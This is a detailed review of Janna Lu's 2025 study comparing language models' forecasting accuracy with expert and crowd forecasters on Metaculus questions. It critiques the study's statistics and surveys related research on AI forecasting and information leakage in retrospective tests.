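# Janna Lu's 2025 test of language models against expert forecasters, and how it compares with related research

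## How Lu tested the models and what they scored

In July 2025 Janna Lu, an economist at George Mason University, posted a paper on how well language models predict real events. Lu gave twelve models 464 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, and compared their accuracy with that of people. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored better than a human crowd had in earlier research. Lu also concluded that o3 was far behind a group of ten experts. That comparison uses the experts' median score across questions but the model's mean score.

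### Forecasting questions and the Brier score

A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a fixed date, and its writer specifies in advance what will count as a yes. One of Lu's questions asked whether the US Department of Agriculture would list a recall of liquid egg as closed before October 1. The producer, Michael Foods, had recalled the batch in June 2024 because the label did not mention milk, and the department had announced the recall. Only one web page, named in the question, could settle the answer. Forecasters answer with a probability, and once the date has passed, the question "resolves" to yes or no.

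Much of what researchers know about human forecasting skill comes from tournaments. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers began entering thousands of volunteers in a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They put the top 2% into separate teams and called them superforecasters. On geopolitical questions, superforecasters were almost 30% more accurate than career intelligence agents, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. A group picked for its good results usually falls back toward the average the next year because some of those results were luck, but Mellers and colleagues reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two years. Top forecasters are therefore a harder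 standard for a model to meet than a crowd of ordinary users.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a single question it is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* questions it is the mean of those squares:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the errors are squared, one miss at 90% adds as much to the total as 81 hits at 90%, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of a forecaster's mean score while barely changing the median.

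### Questions, news and prompts

Lu's main set has 334 questions from July to September 2024. She used a second set of 130 questions, from October to December 2024, to check the first. The data came from Metaculus' tournaments for forecasting bots, which are programs that submit predictions without human help. Only bots could forecast in the summer tournament, according to the rules in Metaculus' *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024). Metaculus (2024) explained in a post on its method that each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted, so no entrant could gain by waiting for more news. The egg question, for example, opened on the afternoon of September 17 and closed exactly a day later. The autumn tournament had 402 questions, compared with the 130 in Lu's second set.

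The twelve models came from four developers. OpenAI made six (o3, o3-pro, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). Anthropic made two, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Lu calls the later one by its nickname, Claude 3.6. The other four were open-weight Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. All twelve date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have long since replaced them, so the scores describe models from that period.

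Lu tested these models outside the tournament. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after every question had resolved, so Lu had to reconstruct what a forecaster could have known on the forecast date. For each question, the model received 30 summaries of news articles from AskNews, a news search service, along with the background, the resolution criteria, the fine print and a date to treat as today. For the egg question, o3 treated September 17, the day the question opened, as today. The test is unfair if the articles or the model's training data reveal the outcome, a problem called information leakage.

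Lu's main prompt, which the paper calls direct prediction, told the model that it was a superforecaster aiming for a low Brier score. The model had to start from a base rate, meaning how often such events happen in similar situations, and then adjust for the latest news and anything unusual about the case. It then had to weigh the evidence on each side and give a range and a single most likely figure, between 0.10% and 99.90%.

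The prompt told the model to use human predictions if there were any, and named FiveThirtyEight, Polymarket and Metaculus as possible sources. The bots in the tournament had no crowd forecast on the same questions to draw on, which Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* lists as a strength of the design. Lu's models had no direct access to one either, but if a news summary quoted betting odds, they would have received some human judgement along with the facts.

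The answers to the egg question illustrate how much the models differed. o3 started from the claim, for which it gave no source, that 85% of small recalls of this kind close within three months. It took off ten points for possible delays and its own uncertainty, added five back because the recall was small and simple, and arrived at 80%. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, drew on news of unrelated listeria and salmonella outbreaks, reasoned that officials would be cautious, and arrived at 30%. The department did close the recall, so o3 scored 0.04 on the question and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.49.

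A model's answer varies from one run to the next, so Lu collected five forecasts per question from each model and combined them using both the mean and the median. The two methods gave similar scores, which differed by no more than 0.008 for any model on the second set.

### The scores

On the main set, o3 scored 0.1352, o3-pro (a version of o3 that uses more computation for each answer) 0.1386, GPT-4.1 0.1542 and GPT-4o-mini 0.2743. A forecaster who gave 63% to every event that happened and 37% to every event that did not would score 0.137, about the same as o3. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than GPT-4o-mini's score.

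The ranking was much the same on the second set. The table gives the scores for the median of the five forecasts, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error indicates how much a score would typically vary between batches of similar questions. The right-hand column gives the scores from a second prompt, for which the models wrote a film scene.

| Model | Direct prompt, 130 questions | Narrative prompt, 130 questions |
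|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 0.1307 (0.0148) | 0.1723 (0.0173) |
| o3 | 0.1375 (0.0156) | 0.1544 (0.0162) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1575 (0.0209) | 0.1693 (0.0219) |
| o4-mini | 0.1626 (0.0206) | 0.1981 (0.0221) |
| GPT-4o | 0.1765 (0.0178) | 0.2127 (0.0165) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.1801 (0.0180) | 0.2687 (0.0235) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1840 (0.0168) | 0.2676 (0.0194) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1891 (0.0176) | 0.2213 (0.0165) |
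| Qwen3-235B | 0.1929 (0.0183) | 0.1898 (0.0209) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1994 (0.0188) | 0.2273 (0.0218) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2145 (0.0216) | 0.1792 (0.0154) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.2781 (0.0219) | 0.3073 (0.0173) |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so on the 334 questions of the main set they should be about 0.6 times as large, or roughly 0.01 for o3. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o-mini is many times larger than that, but the gap between o3 and o3-pro is too small to tell them apart, and the two swap places between the sets. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate errors suggest, because all the models faced the same questions, but neighbours in the table are still best treated as tied. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3, even though only R1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

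Lu's "median Brier scores" are means over all questions, and "median" refers to the middle one of a model's five forecasts on each question. Lu's appendix supports this reading, since o3-pro's scores by subject, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, average to exactly the reported 0.1307.

Lu wrote that the best models "ostensibly surpass" the human crowd, and the qualifier is warranted. The benchmark is a Brier score of 0.149, which Danny Halawi and colleagues reported for a crowd in 2024. Lu also cites a crowd score of 0.121 from ForecastBench, a separate test of AI forecasting, and o3 did not match that score. Both crowd scores come from other questions, and easier questions produce lower (better) scores for anybody. Lu's result therefore places o3 in the range of human crowd scores, but it does not compare o3 with a crowd on the same 464 questions.

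### The film script

Lu also tested a narrative prompt, which asked the model to act as a script writer and write a scene set on the day after the question's deadline. In the scene, two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss whether the event happened. They have news only up to a certain date and statistical models that are "NEVER wrong". One of them has to state the probability their models had given, which must be above 50% if the event happened in the story and below 50% if it did not. Lu scored that number as the forecast.

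Most models were less accurate with the script than with the direct prompt. On the main set, o3's score worsened from 0.1352 to 0.1985, behind the score that GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, got on the second set with the direct prompt. On the second set, o3's score worsened much less, and ten of the twelve models did worse with the script. Claude 3.6 Sonnet went from 0.1801 to 0.2687, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. The exceptions were the two Qwen models. The larger one hardly changed, and Qwen3-32B improved from 0.2145 to 0.1792.

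Lu suggests that jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules, may make its answers less accurate when they wrap a request in fiction. That may be so, but the experiment changed more than the fictional framing. The script had to stay under 150 words, while the direct prompt required base rates and a written weighing of the evidence. Lu also told the model that the numbers given by the script's characters, Silver and Tetlock, were infallible, and made it decide on an outcome before giving a probability. Any of these differences could have reduced accuracy without the fiction. Lu did not run a test that kept the careful instructions and added only the story, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the fiction.

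### Subjects and overconfidence

Lu sorted the questions by subject with a language model's help. Of the 334 questions in the main set, 112 were about politics and 82 were about economics and finance. The other subjects had far fewer questions, and the smallest two, the environment and the arts, had 16 each.

Lu reports that all the models forecast politics notably better than economics. On the second set, with the direct prompt, that holds for ten of the twelve. For example, o3 scored 0.0873 on politics and 0.1549 on economics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini did better on economics. The evidence for the main set is less clear. In the appendix's table of narrative scores by subject, the o3-pro row averages to 0.1386, exactly that model's direct score, so the row almost certainly comes from the direct test. If so, o3-pro scored 0.1170 on politics and 0.1437 on economics on the main set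 with the direct prompt, a smaller gap in the same direction.

If o3-pro's errors vary about as much within a subject as they do across the whole second set, its politics score (0.0891) is better than its economics score (0.1359) by only a little more than one standard error. The pattern is plausible, and its recurrence in both sets is some evidence for it, but it is not firmly established. Sports scores in the second set are even less reliable because they rest on only six questions. All twelve models scored worse than 0.25 on those questions, but on the main set, which had 32 sports questions, o3-pro scored an unremarkable 0.1697.

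Lu offers two explanations for the models' weakness in economics. The subject may require a better theory of the world than they have, or short-term financial outcomes may be close to random. One of the example questions supports the second explanation. It was whether Tesla's shares would close at $230 or more on September 30, 2024, when the most recent price in the background text was $230.29. A better theory of the world would probably not have moved anyone's forecast far from 50%.

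The other recurring fault was overconfidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Lu's plots of forecasts against outcomes show the models doing reasonably well on events they rated below 10%, but worse on those they rated as likely. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated higher happened far less often than it predicted. Qwen3-32B gave near certainty to events that happened about half the time. o3 and o3-pro were better calibrated. With the film script, the two Claude models erred in the opposite direction, giving 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

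Other people's bots showed a related bias in the live tournament. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of the nine best bots from the summer of 2024, events given a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. On the five questions where the combined forecast did worst against the human professionals, it was between 70% and 75%, and the answer was no each time. Those bots used their builders' own prompts and searches, so Lu's set-up probably doesn't explain the tendency to overestimate how likely events are. Whoever runs the system can correct this fairly easily by using a fixed rule to lower its forecasts.

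### Lu, the funding and a change of wording

Lu earned a doctorate in economics at George Mason in 2025 under Tyler Cowen, then evaluated models at FeatherlessAI, an AI company. Lu had also competed in the tournaments that supplied the questions, finishing ninth among more than 50 entrants in the third quarter of 2024 and seventh among more than 40 in the fourth. Funding for the study came from Emergent Ventures, a grant program that Cowen created in 2018, according to InfluenceWatch's *Emergent Ventures*. AskNews provided free use of its news search, and Metaculus shared its data. Lu received comments on a draft from Cowen and from two of the models tested, Claude and o3.

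Lu called the ten human experts superforecasters in early versions of the paper. The third version changed this to "expert forecasters" in the title, but the tables and conclusion still use the old word. The change was probably made because "superforecaster" is a trademark of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project. These ten people worked for Metaculus, which picked them for their past results and calls them Pro Forecasters. They may well be as good as superforecasters, but the published research on superforecasters is about a different group of people, so its findings don't necessarily apply to them.

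## Does the study show that experts beat the models?

The study does not show that experts beat the models. Lu compares a score of 0.0225 for the ten experts with 0.1352 for o3, which makes the experts look six times as accurate. But the experts' score is their squared error on their median question, while o3's is its average over all its questions. The table that lists the experts' 0.0225 also gives their average, 0.1573, which is slightly worse than o3's. Better evidence from the same tournaments favours the experts, but only over bots that ran on models older than o3.

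### A median against a mean

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast five questions. Ana gives 90% to the right answer on four of them and 10% on the fifth, so her squared errors are 0.01 four times and 0.81 once. Her median is 0.01 and her mean, which is her Brier score, is 0.17. Ben gives 65% to the right answer every time, so his median and mean are both 0.1225. Ben has the better Brier score, but comparing Ana's median with Ben's mean would make Ana seem about twelve times as accurate.

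Using the median also favors overconfident forecasters. A forecaster who answers only 0% or 100%, and is right on 51 of 100 questions, has a median Brier score of zero but a mean of 0.49.

The experts' record looks like Ana's. An average of 0.1573 over 157 questions means a total squared error of about 24.7. The better half of the questions, with errors of 0.0225 or less, contributed at most 1.8 of that. The other 78 must therefore average at least 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% on each. This counts against the experts less than it seems to, because any confident forecaster scores badly on their worst questions. Metaculus found that its experts, the Pros, were willing to forecast below 2% or above 90% in the summer tournament, while the bots stayed closer to the middle. On the five questions where the bots beat them by the most, the Pros had forecast more than 89% or less than 11%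 and were wrong.

o3's figure is certainly a mean. Its subject scores, weighted by question counts, average to exactly 0.1352, just as o3-pro's did on the second set, and medians don't generally combine that way.

The experts' 0.0225 appears to be the median of their squared errors across questions, whereas an ordinary Brier score is the average. It is exactly 0.15 squared, and their median on the second set, 0.0196, is exactly 0.14 squared. The experts answered 157 questions in one set and 41 in the other. Both numbers are odd, so a median across questions would be the squared error on a single question, and forecasts in whole percentages would make it the square of a whole percentage. An average would equal such a square only about one time in thirty. These figures make it unlikely that "median" meant the middle of the experts' ten forecasts on each question, as it means the middle of five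 for the models. That reading would offer a possible defence of Lu's comparison, because it would make 0.0225 an ordinary Brier score.

Metaculus' figures for the summer also imply that the Pros' Brier score was well above 0.0225. In the 20% of questions where the Pros' combined forecast was highest, it averaged 83%, but 28% of the events did not happen. Each miss has a Brier score of about 0.69, so these questions alone add nearly 0.04 to the Pros' average.

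### Means on both sides

Lu's tables allow a fairer comparison, though still a rough one.

| Question set | Forecaster | Questions | Mean squared error (Brier score) | Standard error | Median squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Experts | 157 | 0.1573 | 0.0189 | 0.0225 |
| Main | o3 | 334 | 0.1352 | 0.0097 | not reported |
| Second | Experts | 41 | 0.1222 | 0.0309 | 0.0196 |
| Second | o3-pro | 130 | 0.1307 | 0.0148 | not reported |

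On the main set, o3 is ahead by 0.022, with a standard error of about 0.021. On the second set, the experts are ahead by less than 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.034, although Lu wrote that they "still do much better than o3-pro". Both gaps are well below the roughly two standard errors usually needed to make chance an unlikely explanation.

Even those standard errors are approximate. They are calculated as if the experts' and models' scores were independent, which probably makes them too large, because the experts' questions are a subset of the models'. The calculation also leaves out the links between related tournament questions, such as those about different thresholds for the same statistic, which makes the standard errors too small.

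The bigger problem is that the experts and the models answered different sets of questions. The mix of subjects matters little, since weighting o3's subject scores by the experts' mix moves its average only from 0.1352 to 0.1365. Difficulty could matter much more. In the autumn tournament, Metaculus deliberately gave the Pros questions that were a little harder and more uncertain than the ones it gave only to bots. Greater uncertainty raises the average score even for someone who knows the true probabilities, from 0.09 on events with a 10% chance to 0.21 on events with a 30% chance. So the table may well make the experts look worse than they were. o3 also forecast after the events, from reconstructed news, while the experts forecast live.

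Lu's comparison favours the experts in one way, because it sets a single model against a group. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a post about ForecastBench, objected that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a group of experts. Ten people bring different knowledge, and some of their errors cancel out, whereas o3's five forecasts all came from one model reading the same 30 summaries. A group of experts could therefore beat o3 even if most of its members could not do so alone.

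A proper test would score both sides on the shared questions only. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, did this to compare models with one another, and their formula would work equally well for o3 and the experts:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\left[(p_i^{\text{o3}} - o_i)^2 - (p_i^{\text{experts}} - o_i)^2\right]$$

Here *I* is the set of questions that both the experts and the model answered, and a positive result favours the experts. A hard question raises both squared errors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect of difficulty. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher redraws the questions at random thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. If the middle 95% of the results include zero, the data don't show which is more accurate.

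Comparing forecasters question by question can reveal differences that separate averages hide. Li and colleagues gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus about 1,500 questions each, and the confidence intervals around their Brier scores overlapped heavily. The paired difference was only 0.009, yet its confidence interval excluded zero. Lu could have made the same calculation for o3 and the experts on the 157 shared questions in her main set, ideally giving less weight to questions from the same family, but her tables do not include it.

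### Metaculus' own comparison

Metaculus did make a paired comparison, using live forecasts, in both of the tournaments that Lu drew on. It set the rules in advance in *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* (2024). Metaculus first ranked the bots on questions that the Pros had not answered and used that ranking to pick a team. It then compared the team's median forecast with the Pros' median on the shared questions. Picking the team on separate questions matters because, with dozens of bots, one of them will beat the experts by luck.

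The head-to-head score on each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. One question was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December 2024 would be at least as high as Anchorage's highest. The bot said 12%, the Pros said 86%, and the answer was yes, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.12/0.86), or −197.

In the third quarter of 2024, a team of nine bots averaged −11.3 over 113 questions, after weighting for related ones. The 95% interval was −21.8 to −0.7. The *p*-value was 0.036, so two equally accurate teams would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. In the fourth quarter, the team was a single bot, which averaged −8.9 over 96 weighted questions, with an interval of −18.8 to 1 and a *p*-value of 0.079.

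In the title of its announcement of the second result, Metaculus said that bots were closing the gap. Readers pointed out that a result short of statistical significance is not evidence of equality, since a study with only one question would also fall short. Metaculus agreed that the title was "a bit dramatic". The improvement from −11.3 to −8.9 could easily have been due to chance. Pooling the two quarters gives a score of about −10, with an interval from roughly −17 to −3, which is fairly good evidence that the Pros were ahead of the best bots in 2024.

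Metaculus gave two examples to show how large a lead a score of −8.9 represents. In one, every event has a 50% chance and the weaker forecaster says 30% or 70% at random. In the other, every event has a 10% chance and the weaker forecaster says 1.9% or 27%. These errors add 0.04 and 0.018 to the weaker forecaster's Brier score, while the gap in Lu's headline is 0.113. The experts' real lead over the 2024 bots was probably several times smaller than that gap, and about the size of the standard errors in Lu's unpaired comparison. Lu's averages could easily have missed a lead of this size, so they don't show that o3 had caught up either.

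Metaculus' results can't show whether the Pros would beat o3, because the bots predate it. The winning bot in the fourth quarter combined three forecasts from GPT-4o with five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Lu's main set, o3 beat GPT-4o by 0.053, more than either of the two Brier figures above. But o3 might still have trailed the Pros, since the best bots were presumably better than GPT-4o with a single prompt. The Pros also stayed ahead of newer bots in the first half of 2025, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus.

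### Conclusions that rest on the gap

Lu inferred from the gap that models lack "some essential component of expert judgment", but this inference loses most of its support without the 0.0225 figure. She suggested that the missing component might be the ability to combine knowledge of a subject with uncertainty, or to recognise and correct one's own biases. She also mentioned preliminary tests in which models changed their forecasts more than superforecasters do when they read opposing news, but gave no figures.

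Metaculus' data show more of what the 2024 bots lacked, and only partly fit Lu's second suggestion. The summer bots were biased towards yes and contradicted themselves. For example, the chance that all cryptocurrencies together are worth more than $1.5 trillion should equal the chance that they are worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion plus the chance that they are worth more than $2 trillion. On sets of questions like this, the bot team's probabilities for the two parts added up to 1.24 times its probability for the whole on average, compared with 1.02 times for the Pros. But the best bot in the autumn was about as well calibrated as the Pros. Its builder, Phil Godzin, made it forecast related questions together so that the answers would agree, and thought that this explained much of its success. Since one engineer could reduce the inconsistency in under 40 hours of work, it is hardly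 evidence that the bots lacked an essential component of expertise.

The Pros' remaining advantage in the autumn was in distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 26 points for the best bot. The bot's smaller gap could be due to poor judgement or poor information. On a question about whether Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company, the bot seems to have used a value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia, when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. The bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance and the Pros gave it 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot scored better on that question despite the error. Metaculus thought that the bot's reasoning generally considered the right factors and that the Pros were better at finding information. Separating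 the two explanations would require giving the experts and the model the same articles.

The best support for something like Lu's idea comes from *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025), which tested four models on the same 150 questions with and without news. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% on finance but fell from 64% to 44% on entertainment. Each subject had only 25 questions, so these changes are uncertain, but the individual mistakes are informative. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no. When given headlines that such a rise was likely, it switched to yes, treating talk about a policy as if it were the policy. This looks like bad judgement, but the study included no human experts, and nobody tested whether they would have resisted the same headlines.

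Lu also extrapolated the trend in the models' scores and estimated that the models would reach the superforecasters' level before May 2027. If the target was 0.0225, as her text implies, she was predicting when models would reach a score that the experts did not average. If the target was the experts' mean on the main set, o3 had already passed it. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters on that benchmark.

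### The claim that models passed the crowd

Lu's other main conclusion, that the best models had passed the human crowd, has a different weakness because both crowd scores she used were measured on other questions. Those scores were 0.149, from Halawi and colleagues, and 0.121, from ForecastBench. The ForecastBench score is the general public's, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes, and superforecasters scored 0.096 on that benchmark.

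o3's 0.1352 lies almost exactly halfway between the two crowd scores, about one and a half standard errors from each, so the choice of standard decides the verdict. Lu warned that such scores are not directly comparable, but her conclusion still says that models "have surpassed the level of a human crowd". Only o3 and o3-pro scored better than 0.149 at all. GPT-4.1, the next best, did not in either set.

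Scores borrowed from other studies are weak evidence here. By the same method, the experts' 0.1573 on the main set would make them less accurate than Halawi and colleagues' crowd, which scored 0.149. It would be odd if ten people whom Metaculus had picked for their records were worse than ordinary users. More likely, Lu's questions were harder, in which case the comparison also understates o3's ability. Metaculus had somewhat more direct evidence for the older systems. In discussing its autumn results, it said that the bot team was less accurate than its users' combined forecast, though not by a statistically significant margin.

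### Reception

The paper seems to have received little attention, mostly in brief citations. Karkar and Chopra list it neutrally as a direct test of models against expert forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, raises the question in its introduction of whether models can match expert humans and cites five recent papers on such systems, but not Lu's. In September 2026, Li and colleagues cited Lu for the claim that larger and newer models "narrow but do not close the gap to human superforecasters". They repeated Lu's conclusion and the word "superforecasters" without discussing the median on which the conclusion was based. Lu does not appear to have published a correction or reply on this point.

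## Tests on questions already resolved: Halawi et al. and the claims of superhuman forecasting

Lu's test was retrospective, meaning the questions had already resolved when she ran the models. Other researchers have used the same method, some to claim that AI had matched or beaten the best human forecasters. Disputes over those claims are mainly about information leakage, which could also have affected Lu's results.

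### How answers leak into a test

Waiting for events to happen takes months or years, and by then developers have often replaced the models. A test on resolved questions gives a score at once and can use hundreds of questions. But researchers must keep the models from using any information from after the forecast date, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed how hard this is.

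Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but publishers edit pages without changing the date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, and allowed only pages dated January to September 2024, one result dated January 14 mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. Correctly dated pages can also hint at later events, because search engines rank old pages by their current relevance. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently displayed results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

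A model's training data can also leak answers. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. This might have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question, and point out that only a model's release date is a strict limit.

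Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. Someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model can detect that it is being tested in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. Paleka and colleagues had no proof that any of these leaks had inflated a published score, but they argued that readers often can't rule it out.

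### The system Lu built on

Lu took the crowd score of 0.149 from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They collected 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites and kept 914 for the final test, all published after the models' stated cutoffs. Given no news articles, most of the 14 models scored around 0.25 or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208.

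In their scaffold, the model split each question into smaller ones and wrote queries to search two news services for articles. GPT-3.5 rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarised the relevant ones. The forecasting model received the 15 most relevant summaries. It had to restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, and check its answer against base rates and for signs of over- or underconfidence.

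They also fine-tuned GPT-4, meaning they trained it further on selected examples. They started with 73,632 forecasts on older questions, each with written reasoning, and kept only those that scored better than the crowd. That rule alone would have taught the model to be overconfident, because a forecast of 99% scores better than one of 80% whenever the event happens, even if 80% was more reasonable. They therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, which left 13,253, and trained on the most recent 6,000. The final system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from an ordinary GPT-4.

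The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. Without fine-tuning, the system scored 0.186, and without fine-tuning or news it scored 0.206, so the news contributed much more than the fine-tuning did.

Halawi and colleagues also tried to keep the choice of test dates from giving away answers. They tested each question at up to five dates between its opening and its end, and based those dates on the scheduled closing date rather than the actual end. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline usually ends early only if the answer is yes, so dates based on the actual end would have hinted at the outcome. Even so, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions needed no forecasting, because they could have resolved in the test period only one way. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only as yes.

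The system did beat the crowd when it forecast only if the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the date was among the first three, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that met these conditions, it scored 0.240 against the crowd's 0.247. The researchers had found the conditions on separate questions, so they did not pick the cases where the system had won. But both scores are barely better than answering 50% every time, and the lead is small relative to the standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004, which the researchers said were probably too low. Using the system this way also requires having the crowd's forecast first. The system may be more useful as a supplement to the crowd. An average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146 on the full test, slightly better than the crowd alone.

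Lu kept the general design of news summaries, structured reasoning and several forecasts per question. She dropped the fine-tuning, left the search and filtering to AskNews, used much newer models and tested each question at only one date.

The crowd score of 0.149 that Lu borrowed covers all five sites. On the 275 questions from Metaculus, the source of all Lu's questions, the crowd scored 0.104 and the system, which was built on GPT-4, scored 0.134. Against those scores, o3's 0.1352 would be well behind the crowd and level with the system. But Halawi and colleagues' crowd had an advantage in timing, because it could use news that came out while a question was open, whereas Lu's models had to forecast when each question opened. On the first three forecast dates, the crowd scored a worse 0.162.

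### FiveThirtyNine and the word "superhuman"

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made the much bolder claim that their bot, FiveThirtyNine, was a superhuman forecaster. The bot used GPT-4o with a search engine and a detailed prompt but no fine-tuning. The researchers defined "superhuman" as roughly as accurate as a crowd of experienced forecasters, since such crowds beat most individuals. They reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the crowd.

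Their technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, also gave Brier scores. The bot scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It moved ahead, to 0.0934, only after recalibration, which adjusts every forecast by a fixed formula. The method was Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

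Here *p* is the original forecast and *p′* the new one. If α is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With α = √3, 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%. This helps a forecaster who is too cautious, as a crowd's average often is. Critics objected that the team had recalibrated the bot's forecasts but not the crowd's. The gaps in score are also tiny for a test of only 177 questions. o3's score had a standard error of nearly 0.01 on almost twice as many questions, though comparing forecasters on the same questions is more precise than that figure implies.

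A more damaging objection came from Danny Halawi, who ran the team's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141, according to *ai forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Halawi also reported that GPT-4o knew Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question, although Phan and colleagues had assumed that its knowledge ended that month. One participant reasonably wanted somebody else to check the re-run before relying on it. Still, the gap of 0.054 is too large for recalibration to explain. Leaks through search should have helped the bot in the re-run too, since it used the same search code. The bot's poor result therefore suggests that the original questions were unusually favourable, or that GPT-4o already knew some of the answers.

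Searches could still leak information from after the cutoff date. One of the team's example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A LessWrong user searched Google for that topic, excluding anything after October 1, 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 19, 2024. The user later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but doubted that the tags were reliable.

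Other users found contradictions in the bot's forecasts. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2040, although the second period includes the first. Phan and colleagues had listed inconsistent probabilities among the bot's limitations, along with poor forecasts of very recent events. In comments elsewhere, team members defended their precautions against leakage and their use of the word "superhuman". Metaculus offered to pay the running costs if the team entered the bot in its live tournament, which would avoid leakage. The team's published evidence does not support the claim of superhuman forecasting, because the bot was behind the crowd before recalibration and far behind it on new questions.

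### The AIA Forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater made a stronger case in November 2025. Its *AIA Forecaster* runs ten agents, each of which searches the news and makes its own forecast. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among them, runs further searches to settle these, and may revise the average forecast. Platt scaling then moves the result away from 50%.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, Bridgewater's system scored 0.1076 and superforecasters scored 0.1110, an ordinary Brier score calculated from their median forecast on each question. The difference is well within chance, so the result is best described as parity. Bridgewater's researchers also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, and the system stayed ahead even with the value of α that gave the superforecasters their best score. This answers one of the objections to FiveThirtyNine.

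They also tested o3 by itself on the same questions, a direct comparison that Lu's paper lacks. o3 scored 0.1221, which was better than the public survey's 0.1451 but 0.011 worse than the superforecasters' score. That gap is about a tenth of the gap in Lu's headline result.

To measure leakage, the researchers had a language model examine the search results for information from after the forecast date. They estimated that 1.65% of results contained some. They then assumed a forecast of 50% on every question with at least five flagged results. The score, measured before supervision and recalibration, worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This is a serious check, but it isn't quite the worst case they called it, because the model missed some leaks. In 502 results the researchers examined by hand, it had caught 16 of 25 real leaks, and one missed article can give away an answer. The check also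 could not detect hindsight in the ranking of articles or in the forecasting model's training data.

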